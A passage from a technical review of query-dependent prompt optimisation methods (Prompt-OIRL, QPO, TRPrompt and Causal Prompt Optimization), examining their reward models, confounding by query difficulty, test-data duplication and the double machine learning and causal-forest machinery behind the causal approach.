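Gong and Wen decline to call any of these effects causal, because the weighting cannot adjust for what the optimiser had learned earlier in its search and most edits change several features at once. Also, if an earlier prompt scored badly partly by chance, the next score will tend to rise whatever the edit was, so an edit that optimisers often make after bad scores will appear to have caused the improvement.

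In a small direct test, Gong and Wen also gave a language model 25 school mathematics problems twice, once with a basic prompt and once with added instructions to reason in steps and mark the final answer. The added instructions raised accuracy from 28% to 60%. In the logs, edits that inserted step-by-step phrases were associated with a fall of 4.8 points in mathematics, an estimate that did not survive correction. Gong and Wen caution that the two results concern different treatments, because the phrases that optimisers insert are often vague, while the instructions in their test specified a definite format.

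## Prompt-OIRL: predicting which prompt will work on a new query

Optimisers such as GEPA need graded answers, so they can test prompts only on queries with an answer key. A new user query has none, and running every prompt on it would multiply the cost. Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL*, proposed using a learned reward model to pick the prompt. Their method, Prompt-OIRL, makes no causal adjustment, so it shows how well a plain learned reward model can do when its training data are clean.

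### How the method works

Sun and colleagues tested six prompts that experts or algorithms had already found useful for arithmetic, including "Let's think step by step:" and instructions to split the question into smaller ones or to imagine three experts discussing it. They ran the prompts on three sets of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K, MAWPS and SVAMP) with three language models (GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and TigerBot-13B-Chat). For each run, they recorded the query, the prompt and whether the answer was right.

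They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, to convert each query and each prompt into 1,536 numbers. These were the inputs to a gradient-boosted classifier, a long series of decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The classifier's output p(x, t) is the predicted probability that the language model answers query x correctly under prompt t. Training minimises the cross-entropy

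L = −(1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ { rᵢₖ log p(xᵢ, tₖ) + (1 − rᵢₖ) log[1 − p(xᵢ, tₖ)] },

where rᵢₖ is 1 if the answer to query i under prompt k was right and 0 if it was wrong. The loss is small when the classifier gave a high probability to what actually happened. "OIRL" stands for offline inverse reinforcement learning, but this step is ordinary supervised classification.

For a new query, the classifier scores every candidate prompt, and the language model runs once, using the prompt with the highest score. With GPT-3.5 and six candidates, this cost about $0.0004 per query, compared with about $0.0056 for having GPT-3.5 answer under all six prompts and then judge its own answers.

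The loss sums over every training query and every training prompt, so each prompt is evaluated on the same queries. This leaves no confounding from query difficulty for a causal correction to remove. If the reward model ranks prompts badly, the cause must be something else.

### Accuracy on new queries and new prompts

Sun and colleagues tested the classifier on new queries, both under the prompts it had trained on and under ten new prompts. They also varied the number of training prompts, averaging over every possible choice from the six. The table gives the share of correct predictions with GPT-3.5. The self-criticism columns show how often GPT-3.5 judged its own answers correctly.

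| Benchmark | Known prompts: trained on 1 | Known: trained on 5 | Known: self-criticism | New prompts: trained on 1 | New: trained on 5 | New: self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 96.0% | 96.0% | 66.2% | 76.7% | 80.3% | 66.1% |
| SVAMP | 96.4% | 96.2% | 80.1% | 82.4% | 86.1% | 79.5% |
| GSM8K | 65.9% | 65.6% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 64.8% | 65.3% |

With known prompts, training on one prompt worked as well as training on five. But data from one prompt contains no comparisons between prompts. The 1,536 numbers representing the prompt were identical in every training record, and a decision tree can split only on an input that varies, so the trained classifier gives every prompt the same score on a given query. Its 96% on MAWPS comes entirely from distinguishing queries that GPT-3.5 tends to solve from queries that it tends to fail.

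The same classifier was right 76.7% of the time on MAWPS under new prompts, again purely by recognising difficulty. Training on five prompts raised this to 80.3%. Some of the gain may come from knowledge about prompts, but five results per query also give a better estimate of difficulty than one. We can't tell from the accuracy figures how much each contributed.

On GSM8K, the classifier did not even separate easy queries from hard ones. With one training prompt, its precision (the share of predicted successes that were real) was 66.3%, almost the same as its accuracy of 65.9%, as expected of a model that predicts success nearly every time. With LLaMA-2 on GSM8K, the best of the six prompts solved only 24.8% of the test queries, so predicting failure every time would have been right at least 75.2% of the time. The classifier trained on five prompts was right 72.6% of the time.

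The classifier can rank prompts well even when its accuracy is low. When it was trained on one prompt, its accuracy for TigerBot on MAWPS fell from 95.2% under known prompts to 46.7% under new ones, mostly because it predicted too many failures. If it underrates all the new prompts equally on a query, their order stays the same.

### High accuracy with no ability to rank

The two abilities can differ greatly. Suppose a model answers the same 100 queries with each of two prompts, F and G. It solves 60 easy queries and fails 30 hard ones with both prompts. Of the other 10, it solves 8 only with F and 2 only with G.

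A reward model that has learned only difficulty predicts success on the easy queries, failure on the hard ones and, say, success on the other 10, regardless of the prompt. It correctly predicts all 180 runs on easy and hard queries and 10 of the remaining 20, so its accuracy is 95%. But it predicts the same result for F and G on every query, so it can't help choose between them. Choosing at random would solve 65 queries on average, while always using F would solve 68.

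A crude reward model could predict success for F and failure for G every time. It would be right about F's 68 successes and G's 38 failures, which is 53% of the 200 runs. Choosing prompts by its scores would solve 68 queries, 3 more than with the reward model that has 95% accuracy.

The choice of prompt matters only for the 10 queries on which the prompts' results differ. A direct test of within-query ranking would count how often the successful prompt had the higher score on those queries. The difficulty-only model would get 50%, counting a tie as half, and the crude model would get 80%. Sun and colleagues instead report accuracy and precision over all runs, but Chen and colleagues later measured rank correlations for reward models with and without causal adjustment.

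Cross-entropy also weights all runs equally. When the choice of prompt seldom changes the result, a classifier can achieve most of its reduction in loss by learning only how difficult each query is. More training data of the same kind would not change how much difficulty and prompt choice each contribute to the loss.

### What the selection results compare

Choosing prompts is a better test of a reward model than predicting success, because one that gives every prompt the same score can beat a good fixed prompt only by luck. The main results are relative gains of 24.3% with one training prompt and 8.8% with five, averaged over the nine combinations of benchmark and language model.

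With one training prompt, Prompt-OIRL solved 59.0% of the queries and the baseline 47.5%, but Prompt-OIRL had far more prompts to choose from. The baseline had to use the training prompt, so its score is the average of the six prompts' scores. Prompt-OIRL could also choose from 110 new prompts: the ten from the accuracy tests and 100 that GPT-4 wrote, such as "Like a bee pollinating flowers, let's gather the essence from each point:".

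A classifier trained on one prompt has no basis for choosing among these 111 candidates. If its inputs were as the appendix describes, every candidate would get the same score. Some notation in the paper suggests that the classifier may instead have received a joint embedding of the query and prompt. The scores would then differ, but the training data would still contain no evidence of which of two prompts works better. The gain is therefore not evidence that the classifier learned to match prompts to queries.

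Sun and colleagues don't report a score for the obvious control, a random pick from the same 111 prompts. They do list the score of the best of the first ten new prompts for each benchmark and language model, and these scores average 60.0%. Picking those prompts requires hindsight, but a fixed new prompt could evidently match the 59.0% without being chosen for each query.

The result with five training prompts is more informative. Prompt-OIRL solved 64.1% of the queries, against 58.9% for the prompt that had done best on the training queries. Prompt-OIRL could again choose from the new prompts, which were unavailable to the baseline. When Sun and colleagues limited the reward model's choice to the five training prompts, it solved 63.0%. So about 4 points of the 5.2-point gain came from choosing a prompt for each query, and about 1 came from the larger pool.

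With all six training prompts, the averages were as follows.

| How the prompt was chosen | Queries solved |
|---|---|
| At random from the six | 47.5% |
| By the language model's confidence in each answer | 56.0% |
| Best of the six on the training queries, used for all | 59.4% |
| By the reward model, from the six | 63.9% |
| By the reward model, from the six and 110 new prompts | 64.6% |
| With hindsight, from the six | 85.1% |

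The fair comparison is between 59.4% and 63.9%, because both rules select from the same six prompts. A reward model that predicted only query difficulty could not have produced this 4.5-point gain, so this one had learned something about which prompt suits which query. The gap between 63.9% and 85.1% overstates the room for improvement, because picking the best prompt in hindsight also counts successes that were due to luck. For example, six identical prompts that each succeed at random half the time would produce at least one success on 98% of queries.

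### Repeated problems in the test data

A reward model can rank prompts on a query either by generalising from other queries or by memorising how prompts performed on that same query. Memorisation doesn't help on queries the model hasn't seen, and there are signs that it contributed to the results.

Sun and colleagues list 19,690 examples for SVAMP and 7,685 for MAWPS. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), who introduced SVAMP in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, count 1,000 problems in it and 2,373 in MAWPS. Each SVAMP problem therefore probably appears about 20 times in Sun and colleagues' data, and each MAWPS problem about three times. Unless the train-test split kept all copies of a problem together, most of the "held-out" queries were also in the training data.

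Even the 1,000 original SVAMP problems are closely related. Patel and colleagues made them by varying 100 seed problems, for example by asking how many pens Mary has instead of how many Jack has. When they split SVAMP for their own experiments, they kept all variations of a seed together.

On GSM8K, where the 7,473 training queries and 1,319 test queries match the standard split, the classifier did no better than a constant guess. GSM8K's problems are also harder, so the contrast doesn't prove that copies explain the 96% on the other two benchmarks.

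A simple look-up did as well as the classifier on MAWPS with GPT-3.5. For each test query, Sun and colleagues found the training query with the most similar embedding and used a prompt that had worked on it. With six prompts, this solved 85.3% of the queries, and the reward model choosing from the same six solved 85.5%. The best fixed prompt solved 71.8%. (Some tables seem to swap the names MAWPS and SVAMP, since nearly identical results appear under both.)

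They also trained a version on pairs of prompts, one that had succeeded and one that had failed on the same query. Because both prompts faced the same query, its difficulty cancels out and the training targets ranking directly. This version solved only 72.5% of queries, barely more than the best fixed prompt. Removing difficulty from the training signal is evidently not enough if the model can't learn which prompt suits which query.

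The most useful evidence on new queries comes from reward models trained on one benchmark and used to choose prompts for another. The table shows the results on MAWPS with GPT-3.5. The fixed prompt is the one that did best on the training benchmark.

| Trained on | Fixed prompt | Reward model, same six prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAWPS | 71.8% | 85.5% | 13.7 points |
| SVAMP | 71.6% | 76.3% | 4.6 points |
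| GSM8K | 69.3% | 70.9% | 1.7 points |

The gain on MAWPS shrinks by two thirds when the reward model is trained on SVAMP and almost disappears when it is trained on GSM8K. The GSM8K-trained model did slightly worse than MAWPS's own best fixed prompt. Some loss is normal when the type of problem changes, so the drop does not measure memorisation alone. But the 4.6-point gain after training on SVAMP is a more realistic guide to how much the method helps with unfamiliar arithmetic problems than the 13.7-point gain after training on MAWPS itself.

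### QPO: writing a prompt for each query

Prompt-OIRL can only choose from a list. Kong, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *QPO*, instead trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write a prompt for each query. They began with 30 prompts from earlier research and 120 rewrites by ChatGPT, and ran all 150 on a small set of queries, so the initial data were fully crossed. When the prompts contain no solved examples, the reward for prompt t on query x is

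R(x, t) = c(x, t) − PPL/10 + c̄(t),

where c(x, t) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c̄(t) is the prompt's average accuracy over all the queries. PPL is perplexity, which is high when the language model found its own answer improbable. Kong and colleagues rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 100 and trained GPT-2 to reproduce each prompt from the query and the reward. For a new query, they ask for a prompt with a reward of 100.

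The data did not stay fully crossed, because Kong and colleagues discarded the records with low rewards, about a third of the total. Since a wrong answer lowers the reward whatever its cause, hard queries will tend to lose more records than easy ones.

They then trained in several rounds. After each round, GPT-2 wrote prompts for a new batch of queries, usually one per query, and they added the results to the training data. For these records, c̄ is the average accuracy of the whole batch, because no prompt has been tried on enough queries to have its own average. A mediocre prompt can therefore get a high reward if GPT-2 wrote it for an easy query. This resembles the company's log, with GPT-2 in place of the staff.

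The harm is probably small. The extra rounds enlarged the data by only 17.1%, and GPT-2 receives the query as input when it learns from a reward, so it can in principle adjust for difficulty. Both steps also improved the results in Kong and colleagues' tests. On three language tasks with no solved examples in the prompt, discarding the low-reward records raised average accuracy from 77.9% to 80.4%.

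With Llama-2-7B, QPO averaged 70.9% on six language tasks, against 68.5% for Prompt-OIRL and 63.8% for prompts from a public collection. These final accuracies do not show whether GPT-2 matched prompts to queries or only learned to write prompts that work well in general. The generated prompts that Kong and colleagues examined individually had rather low accuracy when used on all the test queries, which is one reason to believe that GPT-2 did match them to queries. A stronger check would be to give each query a prompt that GPT-2 wrote for a different query and measure how much accuracy falls.

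### TRPrompt: learning from written criticism

A score of 0 or 1 doesn't show why a prompt failed, so *TRPrompt* (Nica, Zakazov and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with written criticism. It uses three copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first writes a prompt for a mathematics question, the second answers the question with that prompt, and the third compares the answer with the correct one and writes a critique of the prompt. *TRPrompt* then trains the first copy to reproduce each prompt from the question and the critique. Finally, it uses TextGrad to search for the ideal critique, which describes a good prompt and leads the first copy to write prompts that work. It repeats this cycle four times.

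Each cycle uses 800 randomly chosen questions with one prompt per question, so the critic never compares two prompts on the same question. On an easy question, the answer will usually be right whatever the prompt, and the critique will be favourable. Difficulty can evidently obscure a prompt's quality in written critiques as well as in numerical rewards. Nica and colleagues suspect that this is why their method gained little on GSM8K, where most critiques were positive and offered little contrast between good and bad prompts.

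They too report only final accuracy. The comparison includes their own reruns of QPO and Prompt-OIRL on GSM8K, on a harder variant called GSMHard, and on MATH, a set of more advanced problems.

| Method | GSM8K | GSMHard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" for every query | 85.6% | 28.0% | 39.4% |
| Prompt-OIRL, six prompts | 84.5% | 28.6% | 21.3% |
| QPO, 500 starting prompts | 86.1% | 30.8% | 37.3% |
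| TRPrompt | 84.5% | 31.8% | 41.4% |

TRPrompt leads on the two harder sets by small margins. On GSMHard, which has only 319 test questions, it gets 12 more questions right than the fixed prompt and 3 more than QPO. On MATH, which has 3,369 test questions, it beats the fixed prompt by 2 points.

Prompt-OIRL scored much lower on MATH than the fixed prompt. If the six candidates were the original ones, they included "Let's think step by step", and always choosing that prompt would have scored 18 points higher. Training on MATH does not seem to have helped. When Nica and colleagues trained the reward model on GSMHard instead, Prompt-OIRL scored 26.5% on MATH, 5 points more than after training on MATH.

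Nica and colleagues were testing Prompt-OIRL as a rival to their own method and may have tuned it less carefully, so the size of its failure on MATH is uncertain. The GSM8K result has better support, because Kong and colleagues reran Prompt-OIRL on that dataset with GPT-3.5 and got 87.5%, against 88.0% for a fixed chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to reason in steps. On SVAMP, they found that Prompt-OIRL beat that prompt by 2.7 points.

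## Causal Prompt Optimization: the method step by step

Chen and colleagues criticize Prompt-OIRL, QPO and TRPrompt on the grounds that learned reward models credit prompts for the easiness of their queries. They expect this to cause errors when a system scores newly written prompts or unfamiliar queries, where the old associations no longer hold. The criticism applies more to a log like the company's than to Prompt-OIRL, whose training data paired every prompt with every query.

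Causal Prompt Optimization has two stages. The first estimates how much changing the prompt would raise the score on a given query. The second uses these estimates to choose among newly written prompts without first running them on the query.

### Turning prompts into coordinates

Each training record contains a query, a prompt and a score between 0 and 1. The baseline, t0, is a plain prompt. For MATH, it is "Solve the following math problem." An embedding model converts each query and each prompt into 768 numbers.

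That is too many for the estimation, so Chen and colleagues shorten the lists with principal component analysis. This technique finds the direction in which the embeddings differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ most, and so on. A text's position along each direction is one coordinate. For MATH, they keep 40 coordinates for the query, written x, and 15 for the prompt, written z. They keep 20 and 10 for VisEval, a set of requests for charts, and 40 and 30 for DABench, a set of data-analysis questions.

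The prompt is now a continuous treatment. The company's log recorded only whether a query received A or B, whereas z gives the prompt's position in a 15-dimensional space, so the method can estimate a score for a prompt that nobody has tested. However, principal component analysis does not use the scores, so it keeps the directions in which prompts differ most, whether or not those differences affect the answers.

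### Subtracting what the query predicts

The method assumes that scores have the form

Y = b(x) + θ(x)ᵀz + ε,

where b(x) is the part that depends on the query alone, including its difficulty, and ε is noise. θ(x) is a list of slopes, one for each prompt coordinate, and θ(x)ᵀz multiplies each coordinate by its slope and adds up the results. The slopes may differ from query to query.

Two gradient-boosted models, similar to the classifier in Prompt-OIRL, then make predictions from the query alone:

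m(x) = E[Y | x] and e(x) = E[z | x].

The first is the query's expected score, averaged over the prompts that such queries received. The second is the average position of those prompts. Averaging the equation for Y over the prompts gives m(x) = b(x) + θ(x)ᵀe(x). Subtracting this from the original equation leaves

Ỹ = θ(x)ᵀz̃ + ε, where Ỹ = Y − m(x) and z̃ = z − e(x).

The term b(x) no longer appears. Ỹ measures how much better a run went than expected for its query, and z̃ measures how unusual the prompt was for that query.

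One coordinate is enough to represent the prompts in the company's log, with z = 1 for A and z = 0 for B. Twenty percent of the easy queries received A, so e(x) is 0.2 and m(x) is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 85 = 86%. For hard queries, e(x) is 0.8 and m(x) is 48%.

| Records | Average score | Ỹ | z̃ | Ỹ / z̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, prompt A | 90% | +4 points | 0.8 | 5 points |
| Easy, prompt B | 85% | −1 point | −0.2 | 5 points |
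| Hard, prompt A | 50% | +2 points | 0.2 | 10 points |
| Hard, prompt B | 40% | −8 points | −0.8 | 10 points |

The last column gives the correct prompt effects, although B led by 18 points on the raw scores.

Once the method has estimated the slopes, the predicted gain of prompt t over the baseline on query x is

τ̂(x, t) = θ̂(x)ᵀ(z − z0),

where z0 holds the baseline's coordinates. Neither m nor e appears in this formula. They serve only to estimate the slopes.

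### Why modest errors in m and e do little harm

Real models would not predict m and e exactly, since shrinkage leaves part of the effect of difficulty unexplained, as it did in the ridge regression on the company's log. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) showed in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* that subtracting predictions from both the outcome and the treatment makes the result much less sensitive to such errors. They called the approach double machine learning because it involves two prediction problems.

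A simpler method would adjust only the scores, subtracting from each recorded score for A the score that a model predicts for the same query under B. With perfect predictions, this gives 9 points, the average effect over the queries sent to A. If the model captures only 80% of the difference between easy and hard queries, it predicts 80.5% and 44.5% for B instead of 85% and 40%, and the estimate falls to 6.3 points.

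If m and e have the same flaw and we fit a single slope to all 200 residuals, the estimate is 5.9 points, while the correct answer is 7.5. That is only a little better, but the two methods behave very differently as the models improve.

| Difference between easy and hard left unexplained | Error when adjusting scores only | Error when adjusting scores and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.7 points | −1.6 points |
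| 10% | −1.4 points | −0.4 points |
| 5% | −0.7 points | −0.1 points |

Halving the flaw halves the error of the simpler method but cuts the error of double machine learning to about a quarter. To see why, let δm and δe be the errors in the two predictions, and let V = z − e(x) be the true residual of the prompt coordinate. With plenty of data, the error in a single slope θ is

(E[δe δm] − θ E[δe²]) / (E[V²] + E[δe²]).

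Each term in the numerator multiplies two errors, so the errors matter only at second order. If each error is around 0.1, their product is around 0.01. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that it is enough for both errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. At 10,000 records, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and its square is 0.01, about the size of ordinary sampling noise. Many flexible methods can reach that rate, but few can predict difficulty accurately enough to make the simpler adjustment safe.

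This insensitivity is called Neyman orthogonality. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as a local property, so it protects against small errors but not large ones. If both models ignored difficulty altogether, the formula would give an error of −25.5 points and the estimated effect of A would be −18 points, the same as in the misleading raw comparison.

Overfitting can also bias the slopes. If the model for m memorised every score it was trained on, every Ỹ would be zero and no prompt would appear to have any effect. Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst divides the records into several parts, predicts the scores and prompt coordinates in each part with models trained on the others, and pools the residuals, so every record is still used. In a simulation with a deliberately overfitted predictor, Chernozhukov and colleagues got estimates well below the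 true value when they didn't split the data, and two-fold cross-fitting removed the bias.

The amount of correction a data set needs depends on who assigned the prompts. Chen and colleagues ran every prompt on every query themselves, so on MATH e(x) should be the same for all queries. When e is known, δe is zero, and the formula gives no bias even if m predicts the scores badly. Subtracting m then only makes the estimates more precise.

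### Slopes for each query

To let the slopes vary between queries, Chen and colleagues estimate them with a causal forest. Each tree in the forest divides the training queries into groups, choosing the divisions so that the effects of prompts differ between groups. For a new query, the forest counts how often each training record falls into the same group as that query, and uses the counts as weights wᵢ(x). With one prompt coordinate, the slope is then

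θ̂(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) z̃ᵢ Ỹᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ(x) z̃ᵢ².

In the company's log, a forest that separated easy queries from hard ones would return slopes of 5 and 10 points. For every new query, it must estimate 15 slopes on MATH and 30 on DABench from the records of similar queries. An ordinary random forest groups queries with similar scores, so it could use most of its splits to separate queries by difficulty. A causal forest doesn't split by difficulty just to group similar scores, since the subtraction has already removed most of difficulty's effect on them.

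### Searching for a prompt

Stage two begins when a new query arrives. A language model reads a seed prompt and writes five variants, and the method computes the coordinates and predicted gain of each. The three best become the seeds for the next round.

| Round | Seed prompts | Generation calls | New candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (the baseline) | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
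| Total | | 7 | 35 |

After the third round, the method pools the surviving prompts from all rounds and picks the one with the highest predicted gain. The task model answers the query only after this selection, using the chosen prompt.

Writing the candidate prompts may well take more compute than answering the query, although Chen and colleagues describe the generation calls as lightweight. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-14B both writes the prompts and answers the queries. Each generation call has to produce five complete prompts, which on MATH may each contain up to seven solved examples.

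On MATH, the prompt-writing model is given the seed prompt but not the query, and is instructed to write advice that suits a wide range of problems. The query affects only which candidates survive. A large pool of prompts, written once and re-ranked for each query, could therefore serve the same purpose without further generation calls.

### Effects that follow a straight line

For any one query, the predicted gain is a straight-line function of the prompt's coordinates. A prompt halfway between two others gets a score halfway between theirs, so it can never beat both. Suppose a coordinate measures how much guidance a prompt gives, and the model solves 60% of similar queries with little guidance, 70% with a moderate amount and 60% with a lot. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, the best straight line is flat, and the method scores all three levels equally. It would also miss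 an instruction that helps only in combination with another, unless a single coordinate captures the combination.

Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, prefer to describe texts by features that are either present or absent, partly because continuous features require extra assumptions about the shape of the effect. Kaddour, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Effect Inference for Structured Treatments*, use the same residual equation but replace the fixed coordinates z with features h(t) that a neural network learns from the data. A straight line in the learned features can represent a curve in the original coordinates, and they prove that, with enough features, this form can approximate a very broad class of effects.

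This flexibility complicates training, because the target for e changes whenever the features change. Kaddour and colleagues therefore train the parts in alternation and give up cross-fitting. Their main theorem covers only fixed features, and they tested the method on graphs, such as molecules, not on text. Causal Prompt Optimization uses fixed coordinates, which make it simpler and closer to the theory, provided that the effects of prompts are roughly linear in those coordinates.

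### What the coordinates capture

Chen and colleagues treat the coordinates as "latent treatments" that correspond to choices in prompt design. To check this, they had GPT-4o rate the VisEval prompts on seven design patterns and correlated the ratings with the coordinates. The first coordinate correlated with the use of constraints (0.179) and with content (0.140), and the fourth correlated with structure (0.137).

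Chen and colleagues call the first two strong, but a correlation of 0.179 means the two measures share about 3% of their variance. If they compared all ten coordinates with all seven patterns across the 201 prompts, chance would produce at least one correlation of that size more than half the time. The check therefore gives little evidence that the coordinates have the meanings assigned to them.

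A ranking requires prompts with similar coordinates to have similar effects, though the coordinates don't need names. Egami and colleagues call a closely related condition sufficiency, which requires two texts with the same reduced description to produce the same average response. In their example of how it can fail, the description records only whether a candidate served in the military, but one text adds that he was dishonourably discharged. Similarly, "put the final answer in a box" and "do not put the final answer in a box" may have nearly the same coordinates, yet a grading program that checks for the box would give them very different scores.

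A prompt writer also cannot adjust one coordinate and leave the others alone. Adding an example changes a prompt's length, tone and structure too, a problem that Gong and Wen call "treatment bundling". Wibisono and Wang (2026) add in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* that an arbitrary point in an embedding space may not correspond to any coherent text. The search avoids this second problem because it writes the prompt first and then computes the coordinates. It also needs only the combined effect of moving from z0 to z. However, the individual slopes do not show the effect of making a prompt stricter and changing nothing else.

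Wibisono and Wang also advise separating the changeable parts of a text from the fixed ones. On DABench, Causal Prompt Optimization mixes the two. Before it embeds a candidate, it puts the question, the file path and the format requirements back into the prompt, so part of z describes the query. That part is fixed for a given query, so the data contain no evidence about how it affects the score.

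### Features that occur together

The literature on text as a treatment describes a kind of confounding unrelated to query difficulty. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, explain it with an experiment by the political scientists Fong and Grimmer, who collected 1,246 biographies of politicians and asked 1,886 voters to rate up to four each, chosen at random, on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the biographies were assigned at random, the voters' own views could not favour any of them. But the biographies that mentioned military service also differed from the rest in education, family and length, and any of these could have influenced the ratings. Randomly assigning whole texts therefore shows which texts people prefer, but not which feature causes the preference.

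The same applies to prompts. Suppose solved examples add 10 points to the score and length adds nothing. In the training data, 90% of long prompts contain examples, compared with 10% of short ones. If the coordinates capture length but not the presence of examples, long prompts will appear to be 8 points better than short ones. A new long prompt without examples will then be predicted to score 8 points higher than a short one without examples, even though their true scores are the same.

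Running every prompt on every query or subtracting e(x) would not prevent this error, because the confounder is in the prompt, not the query. For a prompt in the training data, the analyst could avoid the error by averaging that prompt's own results. But nearly all the prompts scored in stage two are new and have no results, so their scores depend entirely on the features they share with other prompts.

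Imai and Nakamura address this by naming the feature of interest in advance, for example military service. They have a language model write or reproduce each text and record the model's internal representation of it. A neural network condenses this representation into a summary of the other features that affect the outcome, and they then compare texts with similar summaries. They warn against adjusting for the full representation, because it reveals whether the feature is present. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) likewise notes that, given the whole text, the probability that it has a certain property is either 0 or 1, so texts with the property have no comparable texts without it.

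Their approach also requires separability, which means that one could in principle change the feature without changing the others. That is plausible for a line about military service, but harder to define for a coordinate that mixes tone, length and content. Under the straight-line assumption, Causal Prompt Optimization holds the other retained coordinates constant when it estimates a slope, but it cannot hold constant anything that the retained coordinates do not capture.

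### Prompts unlike the tested ones

Even if each of the fifteen coordinates could only be high or low, there would be 32,768 combinations, and the 201 prompts in the MATH data could cover at most 0.6% of them. Egami and colleagues require every combination of text features to have some chance of occurring. Causal Prompt Optimization instead relies on the straight-line assumption to produce estimates for untested combinations, so the accuracy of those estimates depends on that assumption.

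Chen and colleagues found that results on VisEval got worse when they kept many more coordinates, which they attribute to weak overlap. But the training data paired every query with every prompt, so overlap was complete for those prompts. A simpler explanation is that more slopes are harder to estimate from the same records, and that similar queries are harder to find with a forest when they are compared on 80 coordinates instead of 20. Overlap is a more serious problem for new prompts, which may be far from any in the training data.

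The predicted gain also grows in proportion to the distance from the baseline. Suppose the slope along some coordinate is 5 points per unit, and all tested prompts lie within 2 units of the baseline. A new prompt 6 units away gets a predicted gain of 30 points, even on a query the model already solves 80% of the time. If the slope has a standard error of 3 points per unit, the prediction has a standard error of 6 points at 2 units and 18 points at 6 units.

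The search makes this worse, because the winner's curse applies to predicted gains as well as to test scores. Two more rounds of variants can then move the candidates further in the same direction. The model that writes the prompts limits this drift somewhat, because it produces ordinary instructions and also wrote many of the training prompts. Capping how far a candidate may lie from the tested prompts would be a more direct safeguard and would need no extra runs.

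## Causal Prompt Optimization: what its experiments show

Chen and colleagues report that Causal Prompt Optimization ranks prompts better than an ordinary learned reward model and beats nine other prompting methods on three benchmarks. They credit both results to removing confounding between prompts and query difficulty. Their training data contained no such confounding, so any real gain must have another cause.

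### Every prompt met every query

To build the training data, Chen and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-14B once on each pair of query and prompt and graded the answers.

| Benchmark | Queries | Prompts | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 185 | 201 | 37,185 |
| VisEval | 102 | 201 | 20,502 |
| DABench | 164 | 160 | 26,240 |

In each row, the number of records equals the number of queries times the number of prompts. Every prompt was tested on every query (a fully crossed design), so no prompt could score higher because it was given easier queries. Chen and colleagues call the assignment of prompts "experimentally controlled".

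The method subtracts two predictions, the query's expected score m(x) and the average position e(x) of the prompts that it received. In a fully crossed test, e(x) is the same for every query. If the 201 prompts have positions z₁ to z₂₀₁, then

e(x) = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₂₀₁) / 201 for every x.

Subtracting this constant shifts every prompt by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change. A model that predicts a prompt's position from the query can fit only noise. DABench is a partial exception, because the embedded text there includes the question and e(x) therefore varies. But this variation comes from the embedding, and every query was still paired with every prompt.

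The ordinary reward model in the comparison was not confounded either. It predicts the score directly from the coordinates of the query and the prompt, and in crossed data such a model can estimate prompt effects correctly without causal adjustment.

### Why the adjusted model might still rank prompts better

An ordinary predictor gains most of its accuracy by learning how difficult each query is. Suppose differences between queries account for 50% of the variance in scores, differences between prompts for 1%, and chance for the rest. After the predictor has explained nine tenths of the variance due to queries, the remaining tenth is 5% of the total variance, still five times the share due to prompts. The next trees in a boosted model will therefore mostly keep splitting queries. The boosted models in Causal Prompt Optimization have at most 100 trees with three levels of splits each. If the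 ordinary model had the same limits, it may have had few splits left for prompts.

*Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) describes this weakness in the S-learner, a single model that uses the treatment as one more input. It can ignore the treatment completely, and its estimated effects can be biased towards zero. The prompts would keep their order if every effect shrank by the same proportion, but the ranking suffers when the model drops some effects, because it then gives the same score to prompts that differ only in the features behind those effects.

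Subtracting m(x) takes difficulty out of the target before the model learns about prompts. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, turned this step into a general recipe called the R-learner. The analyst first estimates m and e with any method that predicts well, then looks for the effect function τ that minimises

Σᵢ { [Yᵢ − m(xᵢ)] − [Tᵢ − e(xᵢ)] τ(xᵢ) }²

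plus a penalty for complicated functions. Here Tᵢ is 1 if record i received the treatment and 0 if it did not. Learning difficulty again would not reduce this loss, so the model can use its flexibility on the effects. For one class of estimators, Nie and Wager prove that moderate errors in m and e do not worsen the bound on the error in τ.

They also give a version for several treatments. Causal Prompt Optimization has the same form, with prompt coordinates replacing treatment indicators. Its forest comes from *Generalized Random Forests* (2016), which presents the subtraction as an improvement on an earlier causal forest.

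*Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) rewrites the R-learner's loss as a weighted regression. The regression's target is the outcome residual divided by the treatment residual. In the company's log, this ratio was 5 points for every easy record and 10 points for every hard one. Each record is weighted by the square of its treatment residual, so records with an unusual prompt for their query get the most weight because they provide the most information about the effect.

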